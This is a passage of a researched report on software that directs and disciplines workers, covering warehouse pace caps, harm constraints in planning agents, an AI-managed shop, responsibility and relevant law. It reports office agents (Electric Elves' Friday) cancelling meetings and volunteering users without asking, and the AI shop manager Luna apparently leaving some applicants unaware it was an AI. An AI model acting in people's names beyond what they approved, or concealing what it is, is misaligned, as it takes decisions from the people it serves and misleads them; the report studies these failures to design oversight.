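In a 2021 trial of job rotation at one warehouse, musculoskeletal disorders, such as strained backs and shoulders, fell by 50% when pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on another job. Their average rate dropped at first from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was above 300. The trial lasted only about three months, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect holds up, a coordinator could protect people by varying their work as well as by reducing it.

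Elderwand proposed a hard cap on pickers' work but did not fully test it. It concluded that a picker should handle no more than 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour excluding breaks, to limit back injuries. The average was 2,398 items per shift. Under the proposal, the software would stop assigning work to anyone going too fast and tell them to take a break. The project estimated that the cap would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%.

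The analysts may have reached that estimate by assuming that risk falls in proportion to the number of items, since going from 2,398 items to 1,940 is itself a cut of 19.1%. But they also found that each additional 100 items raised the risk of injury by 0.7–0.9%. If that finding and the estimate refer to the same kind of risk, the cap would reduce it by only about 3–4%.

Amazon says its trial of Elderwand showed that the measure was ineffective, but an Amazon witness quoted by the Senate HELP Committee said the software had not been able to enforce the limit. The planned trial was also too small to detect an effect on injuries. It is therefore evidence that this software failed to impose a limit, but not that a working limit would fail to protect people. Amazon kept an hourly prompt to stretch or breathe for 30 seconds, although according to one of its own documents, the prompts had not reduced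 recorded musculoskeletal injuries.

In its reply to the report, Amazon calls Soteria flawed. It says that from 2019 to 2023 its recorded injury rate in the United States fell by 28%, and its rate of injuries that kept people off work for at least a day fell by 75%, while deliveries became faster. It attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers. If so, the figures are weak evidence about what happens when an individual picks faster. The company also cites a Washington State judge's ruling, after six weeks of testimony, that the state regulator had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. The ruling is a reason not to treat the danger as proven, but it doesn't show that there is no danger.

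Amazon adds that it bases its expectations on what each site's team achieves. This makes a target attainable for most people, but it doesn't cap the pace. If everyone speeds up to avoid being among the slowest, next week's expectations can rise. A workload cap has to be based on what people can safely do, even if they are currently doing more.

Software can also reduce strain without slowing anyone down. Amazon says its algorithms now direct workers to shelves between shoulder and mid-thigh height, and that this reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5%. C could similarly give the heaviest loads to the vehicles.

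### The strain of supervising agents

People who give orders to software can become overloaded too. In *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers about mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* that people whose AI work needed close oversight spent 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Respondents rated themselves more productive with up to three AI tools, but their ratings fell sharply at four or more.

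Some participants in the study felt a "buzzing" or a fog and had to leave their computers, and others said they made more small mistakes. Among those who reported brain fry, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the rest. The Decoder quotes one engineering manager in the study who was "working harder to manage the tools than to actually solve the problem".

These findings are self-reported and come from a single survey. People in demanding jobs may use more tools and also be more tired, so the fall at four tools doesn't show that a fourth tool is harmful. The amount of checking may matter more than the number of tools. According to Rogelberg, reading and interpreting a model's text takes a lot of oversight, while an agent doing administrative tasks needs less. Strain was also lower where managers provided training and support.

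Rogelberg reports that researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, followed a 200-person technology company for eight months and found that AI tools increased employees' workloads and led to more burnout. The researchers recommended keeping AI work to a set part of the day and pausing before difficult decisions.

Some practitioners limit how many agents they run. Brian Elliott, an adviser on the future of work, told the Financial Times that he runs no more than two or three at once, although he has heard people say that engineers should use ten. His limit is close to the three tools in the survey, but it is one person's experience, and the right number must depend on how often each agent needs attention.

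The dispatcher can estimate her own limit the same way as Ben's. Investigating six of C's orders takes her half an hour per shift. If she supervised ten coordinators as carefully, she would spend five of her six hours on random checks and have one hour left for appeals, emergencies and a break.

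## What stops harmful orders, and who answers for them?

A coordinator can stay within every workload cap and still do harm. C, the relief team's software coordinator, might send a well-rested Ana into floodwater. It might dock her points for a delay that somebody else caused, track her phone on her day off, or promise a shelter on her behalf that she will work on Sunday. A program can check a route against a flood map before it sends an order, but a person usually has to judge whether Ana deserves a penalty.

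### Building harm avoidance into plans

In Isaac Asimov's stories of the 1940s, robots must obey people, but a higher law forbids them to injure anyone or to let anyone come to harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, treated this as an engineering problem. In one of their examples, a program that has to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

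They proposed two kinds of constraint for a program that plans its actions in advance. Let K be a condition worth protecting, such as "Ana is out of floodwater". Let W₀ be the state of the world when the program receives its order, Wⱼ the state after step j of the plan, Wₙ the final state and G the goal. A ⊨ B means that A guarantees B.

dont-disturb(K): if W₀ ⊨ K, then Wⱼ ⊨ K for every step j

restore(K): if W₀ ⊨ K, then Wₙ ⊨ K, unless G ⊨ ¬K

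Under a dont-disturb constraint, the program may never make K false, even briefly. Under a restore constraint, it may make K false along the way but must make it true again by the end. The program must refuse an order that it can carry out only by breaking a dont-disturb constraint, but an order overrides a restore constraint. For example, if C borrows a shelter's generator, it should return it unless the dispatcher has ordered it to leave the generator at the hospital.

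Before adding an action to its plan, the program compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint. If it finds a conflict, it has four possible repairs. Suppose the constraint is "every member is out of floodwater or in a boat", and Mill Street floods whenever a sluice gate is open:

| Repair | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Accepts the action, because the bad effect was already there | Ana was already in the water when C received its order |
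| Confront | Removes the condition that leads to the bad effect | C gets the gate closed before she sets off |
| Evade | Satisfies the constraint in another way | C gets her a boat |
| Refuse | Drops the action and looks for another plan | C sends her by a different road |

The program in the disk example could evade the problem by copying the files to tape before deleting them.

Disavowal shows a gap in the scheme. The constraint forbids the program to create new violations but does not require it to end existing ones, so C could leave Ana in the water. Weld and Etzioni considered also requiring the program to protect people from dangers it had not caused, but they expected users to find such a program extremely annoying and feared that it might neglect useful work to search for dangers.

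Their method also assumes that the program knows everything relevant about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects. A relief team meets none of these conditions, since the river rises and Ana decides for herself how to drive.

The hardest part is listing the harms. A constraint about floodwater would not stop C from sending Ana to a house with a gas leak. Even with a constraint about gas, C would miss the danger if its description of the delivery didn't mention gas. Some harms are also hard to state as conditions that a program can test. Undeserved penalties are one example, although C could at least check that a member had received an order before penalising them for ignoring it. Harm constraints therefore work best for a short list of known physical dangers.

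### Office assistants that acted in people's names

Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, adapted the idea to agents that cannot be sure what their actions will do. They used a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state after each action and assigns rewards for good results. Their four types of safety constraint forbid or require certain behaviour, regardless of the rewards.

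Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) define the four types in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. If a user forbids a state, the agent must follow a policy with zero probability of ever reaching it. If a user requires a state, that probability must be one. Users can forbid or require an action in a given state in the same way. Forbidding a state also rules out any earlier state from which every available action might lead to it. If every road out of the depot yard might lead Ana into floodwater, and C may not risk that, then C may not send her to the yard either.

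From June to December 2000, ten people in a research group at the University of Southern California used a system called Electric Elves. It gave each of them a software assistant, called Friday, that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations, order lunch and post its user's location on a web page.

An early version of Friday learned from its user's past choices when to decide alone and when to ask. If it asked and got no answer, it waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then had it decide for itself after five minutes, which led to new mistakes. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director and volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. In another case, Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

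The remedy was to plan a whole sequence of steps, which Scerri and colleagues call a transfer-of-control strategy. The agent can hand the decision to the user, take it back, or buy time by changing the arrangement, for instance by delaying the meeting. In the simplest case, the expected value of a strategy is

EU = ∫ P(t) × (Q(t) − W(t)) dt

P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of that decision and W(t) is the cost of keeping everyone waiting until then. For two kinds of meeting, the researchers calculated these values:

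| Meeting | Agent decides at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, delay the meeting, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small; user active and in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Large; user passive and out of the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Asking first is well worth it in the first case but pointless in the second, where the user probably won't answer in time. A fixed rule such as "ask, then decide after five minutes" cannot suit both cases.

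The new version gave a wrongful cancellation a heavy penalty, so Friday asked before cancelling. It also favoured one long delay over many short ones, and a fourth delay carried an infinite penalty. Users could add their own constraints. Some users barred Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others barred it from acting without asking while they were at their desks. Together, ten such constraints eliminated 1,180 of the model's 2,760 states, and Friday could compute its policy 28% faster.

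The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes by itself. Scerri and colleagues report that Friday never repeated the four mistakes. They evaluated their own system in their own office, with no comparison group, so this is good evidence that the method removed known faults but doesn't show much about how it would work elsewhere.

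The constraints did little about monitoring. Users felt they had less privacy once their agents tracked and published their location. Some started coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting. The model did not include this pressure, so better planning could not reduce it. *Electric Elves* (2008), a retrospective by the project team, lists privacy and social norms among the issues the team had not anticipated.

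Later work extended these ideas to larger teams. *Asimovian Multiagents*, by Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues, for example, applied Asimov's laws to teams of people and agents. Agents built on language models do not normally choose from a complete list of states, so a proof about a policy cannot cover them. A designer can still add a separate check that blocks any order on a forbidden list before it reaches the people the model directs.

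### A price or a prohibition

The infinite cost of a fourth delay was really a prohibition written as a price. Suppose C has to get insulin to a school. The dispatcher values the delivery at 600 points if it takes 20 minutes and 300 if it takes 40. C could treat an accident as a cost and choose the option with the highest expected score:

| Option | Value of the delivery | Chance of an accident | Score if an accident costs 10,000 | Score if an accident costs 100,000 |
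|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Street, 20 minutes | 600 | 1% | 500 | −400 |
| Ring road, 40 minutes | 300 | 0.05% | 295 | 250 |
| No delivery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C sends Ana down Mill Street if the penalty for an accident is set below about 31,600 points, and by the ring road if it is set higher. Ana's safety would depend on that setting, but few dispatchers could explain why they had chosen a number above or below the threshold.

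If C must never risk an accident, no one has to put a price on accidents, but C can't send anyone anywhere, because every real road, including the ring road, has some risk. An infinite cost has the same effect. A workable constraint needs a threshold, such as a maximum risk of one in a thousand per trip. C must then reject Mill Street however much the delivery is worth, and can choose the best remaining option.

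The threshold is a judgement too, but the dispatcher can state it openly and Ana can object to it. The threshold also has to cover the whole shift. If all 54 deliveries had the ring road's risk, the chance of at least one accident would be about 2.7%, even though each trip would meet a threshold set for single trips.

A serious objection to using constraints instead of penalties is that a patient may die while C protects Ana from a 1% risk. This is one reason constraints should sometimes have exceptions, but bonus points shouldn't be enough to trigger one. It would be better for the dispatcher to explain the danger to Ana and ask whether she is willing to go. Penalties are adequate for lesser harms, such as a late meeting or an untidy depot.

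### Refusing an order and stopping work

Ana may see a danger that no constraint covers. If the team's rules give her a right to refuse, she no longer has a duty to make the trip once she reports the danger, and C cannot penalise her while somebody checks the report.

The right should not depend on her being correct. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the water ahead is too deep, and a mistaken refusal costs 300 points. By refusing, she expects to lose

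0.7 × 300 = 210 points

If a driver could be penalized for honestly refusing to drive through water, she would have a reason to drive on despite a serious risk. She should therefore face no penalty for an honest refusal, even if the water turns out to be shallow.

Ben could abuse this by reporting a danger whenever he got a dull trip. C could ask what he had seen, send a vehicle to check and give him other work in the meantime. If he often refused and nobody ever found anything, the dispatcher could talk to him about it. Before C offers Ben a trip that Ana has refused, it must tell him that she refused it, because otherwise her refusal would pass the danger to him.

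Stopping work goes further than refusing, because it halts other people's work too. On Toyota's assembly lines, workers can pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if nobody fixes the problem in time. Ana might similarly be allowed to stop every trip through Mill Street. If the danger could affect the whole team, she might stop all four members for 15 minutes, and the dispatcher would then have to confirm the stop or lift it. If the alarm were false, the team would make about two and a half fewer deliveries.

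People who have the right to refuse an order may not use it. The people who played Colored Trails were reluctant to break any rule even though the instructions allowed it, and many people who wanted to stop renaming files kept going when a robot told them to. C should therefore mention the right to refuse in any order that involves risk. Giving the vehicles their own constraints would also help. If C's flood map is out of date, D1's sensors may still detect the water, and D1 can refuse the order.

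### Review before a penalty

C can hold back a points deduction until a person has reviewed it, just as the team can suspend one during an appeal. If Ana lost a day's pay or her job, the harm would be much harder to undo, so a person should decide before either happens.

The reviewer needs more than C's own records. C's log may show that Ben left the depot 20 minutes late, but not that Ana's van was blocking the gate. If the dispatcher only reads the log, she will approve the penalty without knowing about the van, though she could find out by taking a minute to ask Ben.

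Some measures can't wait for a review. If Ana seems to be falling asleep at the wheel, C should be able to take her off the road immediately. The team should treat this as a safety measure, not a penalty, and keep paying her until somebody has reviewed the decision.

### A shop with an AI manager

Luna, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, has managed a shop in San Francisco since April 2026. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the start-up Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and told it to run the business and manage two human employees.

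Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire. *Study reveals AI retail agent runs $100k shop in San Francisco*, in The News International, reports that some applicants did not realise they were talking to an AI. One of them remarked that Luna's camera was off, and Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face, according to a Bloomberg account relayed by the Ukrainian site bzh.life in *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Applicants can't decide whether to accept an AI manager if they don't know there is one, so Luna should have told everyone at the start.

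Luna also made scheduling mistakes. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that it once failed to roster anyone, and the shop stayed closed for three days. It also scheduled too few people for a busy weekend, and changed the plan after discussing it with the team. The employees had some protection from these mistakes because they legally work for Andon Labs. bzh.life reports that when Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the pay.

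Luna made news in August for the dismissal of an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended the dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out. In this report's terms, Luna proposed a sanction and Andon Labs imposed it.

On those figures the dismissal doesn't look undeserved, but the way Luna reached it is more worrying. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had lost track of a policy it had written and needed to be reminded of it. Such a manager could just as easily forget an excuse it had accepted or a day off it had granted. A team can reduce this risk by keeping rules and exceptions in a shared record and requiring the software to check it before proposing any penalty.

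The founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, told Observer that they are testing what such agents can and cannot do. They expect AI to manage people regardless of what they do, and would rather be the first to try it while monitoring every interaction. Petersson has also said that the company wants to automate every part of an organisation. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop except marketing for the start-up. The shop could be both a test and marketing. By September it had no customers and was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

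This is one small, closely supervised and heavily publicized shop. It shows what kinds of mistakes an AI manager can make, but not how common they would be. An ordinary employer might also have nobody watching every message.

### Fining the software or its principal

If Luna paid a fine out of its budget, Andon Labs would lose the money. C doesn't own anything, and losing points affects its choices only if somebody has designed or instructed it to avoid losing them. A penalty therefore deters only if it reaches someone who can change the software and has a reason to.

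Suppose the relief agency could pay $400 a shift to have someone check the roads. Without the checks, there is a 2% chance per shift of an accident that leads to a $50,000 payment. The agency's decision depends on who has to pay:

| Who bears the loss | Agency's expected loss per shift | Do the checks save it money? |
|---|---|---|
| C's points account | $0 | No |
| A separate company that runs C, which the agency has given only $10,000 | $200 | No |
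| The agency | $1,000 | Yes |

The second row assumes that nobody can recover more than the separate company has. Even in the last row, the agency would save money by skipping the checks if only one accident in three led to a payment.

Perhaps the supplier should pay as well as the agency if the fault is in C's program, because the supplier can probably fix it more cheaply. An article from Brooklyn Law School proposes requiring a robot's creator to build in constraints and holding anyone who disables them responsible for the harm.

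Robin Murphy, an expert on rescue robots, and her colleague Woods rewrote Asimov's laws with a similar aim. As *Science Fiction's Robotics Laws Need Reality Check* explains, their first law binds people, not robots. People may use a robot only as part of a working arrangement that meets the strictest legal and professional standards for safety and ethics.

### Degrees of responsibility

Several people may have had a chance to stop a harmful order. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to measure how responsible each of them is. Let k be the smallest number of other things that would have to be different before the outcome depended on this person alone. If the person's act was a cause of the outcome, their degree of responsibility is

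1/(k + 1)

When a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter could have changed the result by switching their vote, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so k is 5 and each has a degree of 1/6.

Suppose C proposes to send Ana down Mill Street, and both the dispatcher and a safety officer approve. The street is flooded, and Ana has an accident. The result depends on what it would have taken to stop the order:

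| Rule for stopping the order | k | Each approver's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 0 | 1 |
| Both must object | 1 | 1/2 |

Under the first rule, the dispatcher and the safety officer could each have prevented the accident alone, so neither can use the other's approval as an excuse. Under the second, the dispatcher's objection would have changed nothing unless the safety officer had also objected. If ten approvers all had to object to stop the order, each would have a degree of responsibility of only 1/10. A team that wants people to take reviews seriously should therefore let any one reviewer stop a dangerous order.

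The degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of a fine. They seem to match some of people's intuitions. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. A version of this measure was better than two simpler models at predicting how participants assigned responsibility.

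The measure does not depend on what people knew, so Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person could have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and nobody knows which rifle has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

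Suppose either approver could have stopped C's order and each expected the other to approve it. The dispatcher thought there was a 5% chance that the street was flooded. The safety officer had read a new warning and thought the chance was 60%. If a flooded street made an accident certain, the dispatcher's degree of blame is 0.05 and the safety officer's is 0.6. If the dispatcher should have read the warning too, her degree of blame is also 0.6.

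Under this definition, a reviewer is less to blame if she trusted someone else to stop bad orders. If the safety officer had trusted the dispatcher to stop nine bad orders in ten, her degree of blame would fall to 0.06, even though she did the same thing. Two reviewers who relied on each other could both appear nearly blameless. A principal can avoid this by telling each reviewer to judge an order as if nobody else would. Chockler and Halpern point out that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter for moral responsibility.

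### Blame on the nearest person

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, warns that people may hold the wrong person accountable when responsibility is unclear. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019) that the wrong person is often the nearest human operator. In her cases, the operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although their instruments had misled them.

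Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens. Other cases give it mixed support. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators criticised Uber's safety practices but also found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she was not merely a scapegoat. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, some people first suspected the pilots, but attention soon moved to Boeing's software. In 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

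Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues tested Elish's claim more systematically in "Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes" (2020). They asked people to assign blame for imaginary accidents in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both had, participants blamed the machine less. Elish's claim therefore seems right as a tendency when the operator also made a mistake, but not as a general rule.

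Luna's shop is a small exception. People at Andon Labs reviewed the dismissal and carried it out, yet the headlines said that an AI had fired someone. That wording suited the company, which wanted attention for its AI manager, but it could also help an employer with something to hide. Blaming the software can protect the people who approved a decision, and blaming the operator who approved it can protect the people who built the system.

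The relief team's dispatcher could easily be blamed for accidents she had little chance of preventing. If she must approve all 54 of C's orders and can stop any of them, her degree of responsibility is 1 for every accident they cause, even if she had only ten seconds to review each order. The agency should record what C showed her and how long she had to decide. If the record shows that nobody could have found the fault in that time, the agency should answer for the accident, because it designed the review.

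## What does the law require when software directs and disciplines workers?

If the relief agency pays Ana and Ben, the law also limits what C may do to them. Few laws stop a program from giving orders. The laws mostly reserve decisions about dismissal for people, restrict the data software may use and the pace it may set, or entitle workers to an explanation and a review.

### The Platform Work Directive

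The most detailed rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. It applies to digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing and food-delivery apps, which organise paid work at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Member states must pass their own laws to implement it by 2 December 2026.

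Suppose the agency becomes a courier platform in an EU country, with C directing Ana and Ben. C could still assign deliveries and routes, but its other powers would shrink:

| Article | Requirement | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The platform may not process certain personal data | Removes C's power to use them |
| 9 | The platform must explain its automated systems in writing | Leaves C's powers intact but exposes how it uses them |
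| 10(2) | Human overseers must have authority to override automated decisions | Makes C's decisions reversible |
| 10(5) | A human being must decide to restrict, suspend or end an account or contract | Removes C's power to suspend or dismiss |
| 11 | Workers can ask for an explanation and a review | Makes C's decisions reviewable |
| 12(3) | Automated systems may not put undue pressure on workers | Restricts the pace and penalties C can set |

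The banned data include anything about a worker's emotional or psychological state, private conversations, and anything collected while the person is neither working nor offering to work. C could not legally track Ana's phone on her day off or predict whether she will join a union. The ban has no exception for safety, so a wristband that detects whether she is overloaded would probably be illegal on a platform, even if she found it helpful.

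By Ana's first working day, the platform must give her a concise description of the systems that affect her, including the main factors they use and the weight given to each. It must also tell her about changes to her working conditions before they happen. The platform must give workers a private way to contact one another and may not monitor it.

The overseers need competence and training as well as authority, and the platform may not punish them for doing their job. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If the evaluation finds that decisions have infringed someone's rights, the platform must prevent a recurrence, if necessary by changing or abandoning the system.

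Ana can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and talk it over with a contact person. If the platform suspends her or refuses to pay her, it must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply.

The deadline for correcting a decision can pass before the deadline for answering a request to review it. The platform must reply within two weeks of the request, but it must correct a decision that infringed Ana's rights within two weeks of making it. If a supervisor wrongly suspends her on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March, the platform must lift the suspension by 15 March but has until 24 March to reply. The platform reviews its own decision, but member states must also give her access to impartial dispute resolution.

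The directive does not make a suspension void just because software imposed it. The platform must correct an unlawful decision or pay compensation, so Ana may remain suspended until someone acts, unless national law gives her more protection.

The ban on undue pressure comes closest to a workload cap, but it sets no numerical limit and doesn't define "undue". Platforms must assess the risks of accidents, mental strain and physical strain from their systems, and take preventive measures. A regulator could object if C gave Ana deadlines she could meet only by skipping her breaks, but it would find it harder to object to a pace that was merely exhausting.

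### Which countries have transposed it

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline for putting the EU's platform work directive into national law, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). The Hungarian news site took its count from EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

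Counts of the countries that have transposed the directive vary a little. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) counted three, not including Lithuania, and eight countries, including Germany, had not even published a draft. As of 27 October, The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) found no country that had fully transposed it. Poland's draft went beyond the minimum, with a procedure for its labour inspectorate to reclassify workers as employees.

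The delay matters because a worker generally cannot enforce an untransposed directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot create a right to a reply within two weeks. The European Commission can take a late government to court, and Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for transposing a whistle-blower directive late. Such a fine puts pressure on the government but doesn't help a courier whose account has already been closed.

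### Automated dismissal in Amsterdam

Workers in the other member states still have the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied directly across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

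Article 22 therefore limits the power to decide alone but does not remove it. How far the limit reaches depends largely on the word "solely". If a person clicks "approve" on everything C proposes, an employer could argue that a human made the decision.

Uber closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal whom it accused of fraud, and the drivers challenged this in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. In March 2021 the district court accepted that Uber's staff had been involved enough in the decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about several of the drivers, because Uber had not shown that the staff's part was much more than symbolic.

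In 2021, the district court had also ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, over its automatic deductions from drivers' earnings. The court treated those deductions as decisions covered by Article 22. By that reasoning, C would need a human check before docking Ana's pay, and perhaps before docking points that determine it.

The EU's Court of Justice extended the article further in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. If the dispatcher nearly always follows C's ratings, a rating may likewise count as the decision, even though she has the formal right to ignore it. This reading is sensible, because otherwise an employer could avoid the law by adding a person who has no real part in the decision.

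The drivers won less on appeal, where the court ordered Uber to explain the decisions but did not restore their accounts. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had still not properly explained the decisions to two of the drivers.

### Amazon's warehouses in France

The GDPR also restricts the data that software can use to judge people. In December 2023, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million over the handheld scanners its warehouse workers use. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* describes three indicators that the regulator considered illegal. One flagged a worker who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Another recorded interruptions of between one and ten minutes, and the third recorded ten minutes or more without a scan. According to EDPB's *Employee monitoring*, the regulator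 thought these indicators led to excessive monitoring, so the company could not justify them by its legitimate interests.

Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, partly annulled the decision and cut the fine to €15 million. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the court found all three indicators lawful. The first detected possible handling errors and did not require anyone to work at a particular speed. The second started only after ten minutes of inactivity, and the third covered only the moments around scheduled breaks.

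The court did uphold the finding that Amazon kept the data too long. The company stored every indicator for 31 days and could not show why it needed each of them for that long. The regulator had suggested that real-time data and a selection of weekly totals would be enough.

The ruling lets employers use software to detect that a worker has stopped, but limits how long they can hold that record against the worker. It has little bearing on pace, since the speed indicator flagged people for going too fast. The original fine may still have had some effect. CPO Magazine reported that Amazon disputed the findings but said it would drop the 1.25-second indicator and raise the idle-time threshold to 30 minutes. The court later held that the law had not required either change.

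### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers workers whether or not they work through a platform. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to recruit people, make decisions on promotion, dismissal or working terms, monitor and evaluate performance, or allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. If C assigned deliveries only by location, that might not count as allocating tasks on those grounds. C would be high-risk if it rated Ana's performance or used her record to decide which trips she gets. A simple program that follows rules written entirely by people may not count as AI under the Act.

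An employer that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer" under the Act, and must:

- follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system works
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- stop using the system and alert the supplier if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
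- tell affected workers and their representatives before using it at work

The supplier must design the system so that overseers can disregard, override or reverse its output. Breaching these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a large company, the maximum is the higher of the two.

An employer can comply with both the duty to keep logs and the French ruling, under which 31 days was too long, by keeping a log of what the system did without keeping every detail of what the worker did. The agency could store C's orders and recommendations for six months and delete the minute-by-minute record of Ana's stops much sooner.

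None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that summer the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems. Since February 2025, however, the EU has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work from biometric data such as their faces or voices. This ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons, which the Platform Work Directive lacks, so the wristband might be legal outside platform work.

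### Dismissal in California

California's Senate Bill 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, forbids employers from relying solely on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss someone (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

If an employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. With the decision, the employer must give the employee a separate written notice stating that it relied primarily on the system and naming someone to contact. The employee can also ask for a description of their data that the system used.

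San Francisco's AI-managed shop will come under this law. When Luna recommends a dismissal after July 2027, people at Andon Labs will have to check the recommendation against evidence such as timesheets and tell the employee how they reached the decision.

The check could be weak. The reviewer may use other evidence, such as witness interviews, but may also rely on the same data that produced the output. A dispatcher who confirmed Ben's late start from C's log alone, without learning about Ana's van, might still satisfy the law. The law also doesn't define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* predicts that this will lead to litigation. Nor does it define discipline, so it is unclear whether losing bonus points counts.

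Once someone shows that an employer used such a system to discipline a worker, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

SB 947 is narrower than its predecessor, SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, SB 7 also covered decisions such as hiring, promotion and the assignment of work, applied to independent contractors, and mostly required employers to give notice before using a system. Under the act, a program can still assign all of Ana's work and set her pay without human review, provided it breaks no other law.

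### Warehouse quotas in California and New York

Two older American laws regulate the pace of work. California's warehouse quota law, AB 701, took effect in January 2022, and New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act took effect in June 2023. Both apply to employers with at least 100 employees at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state's warehouses. Employers must describe each quota in writing, along with the penalty for missing it. They may not require workers to meet a quota that prevents them from taking meal or rest breaks or using the bathroom, or punish workers for missing such a quota.

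Workers in New York and California can ask for data on their own speed. New York also lets them see combined data for similar employees at the same site, which helps them check whether a target is realistic. In California, time spent following safety rules counts as productive time, so a program cannot mark a worker down for taking the time to lift a box properly.

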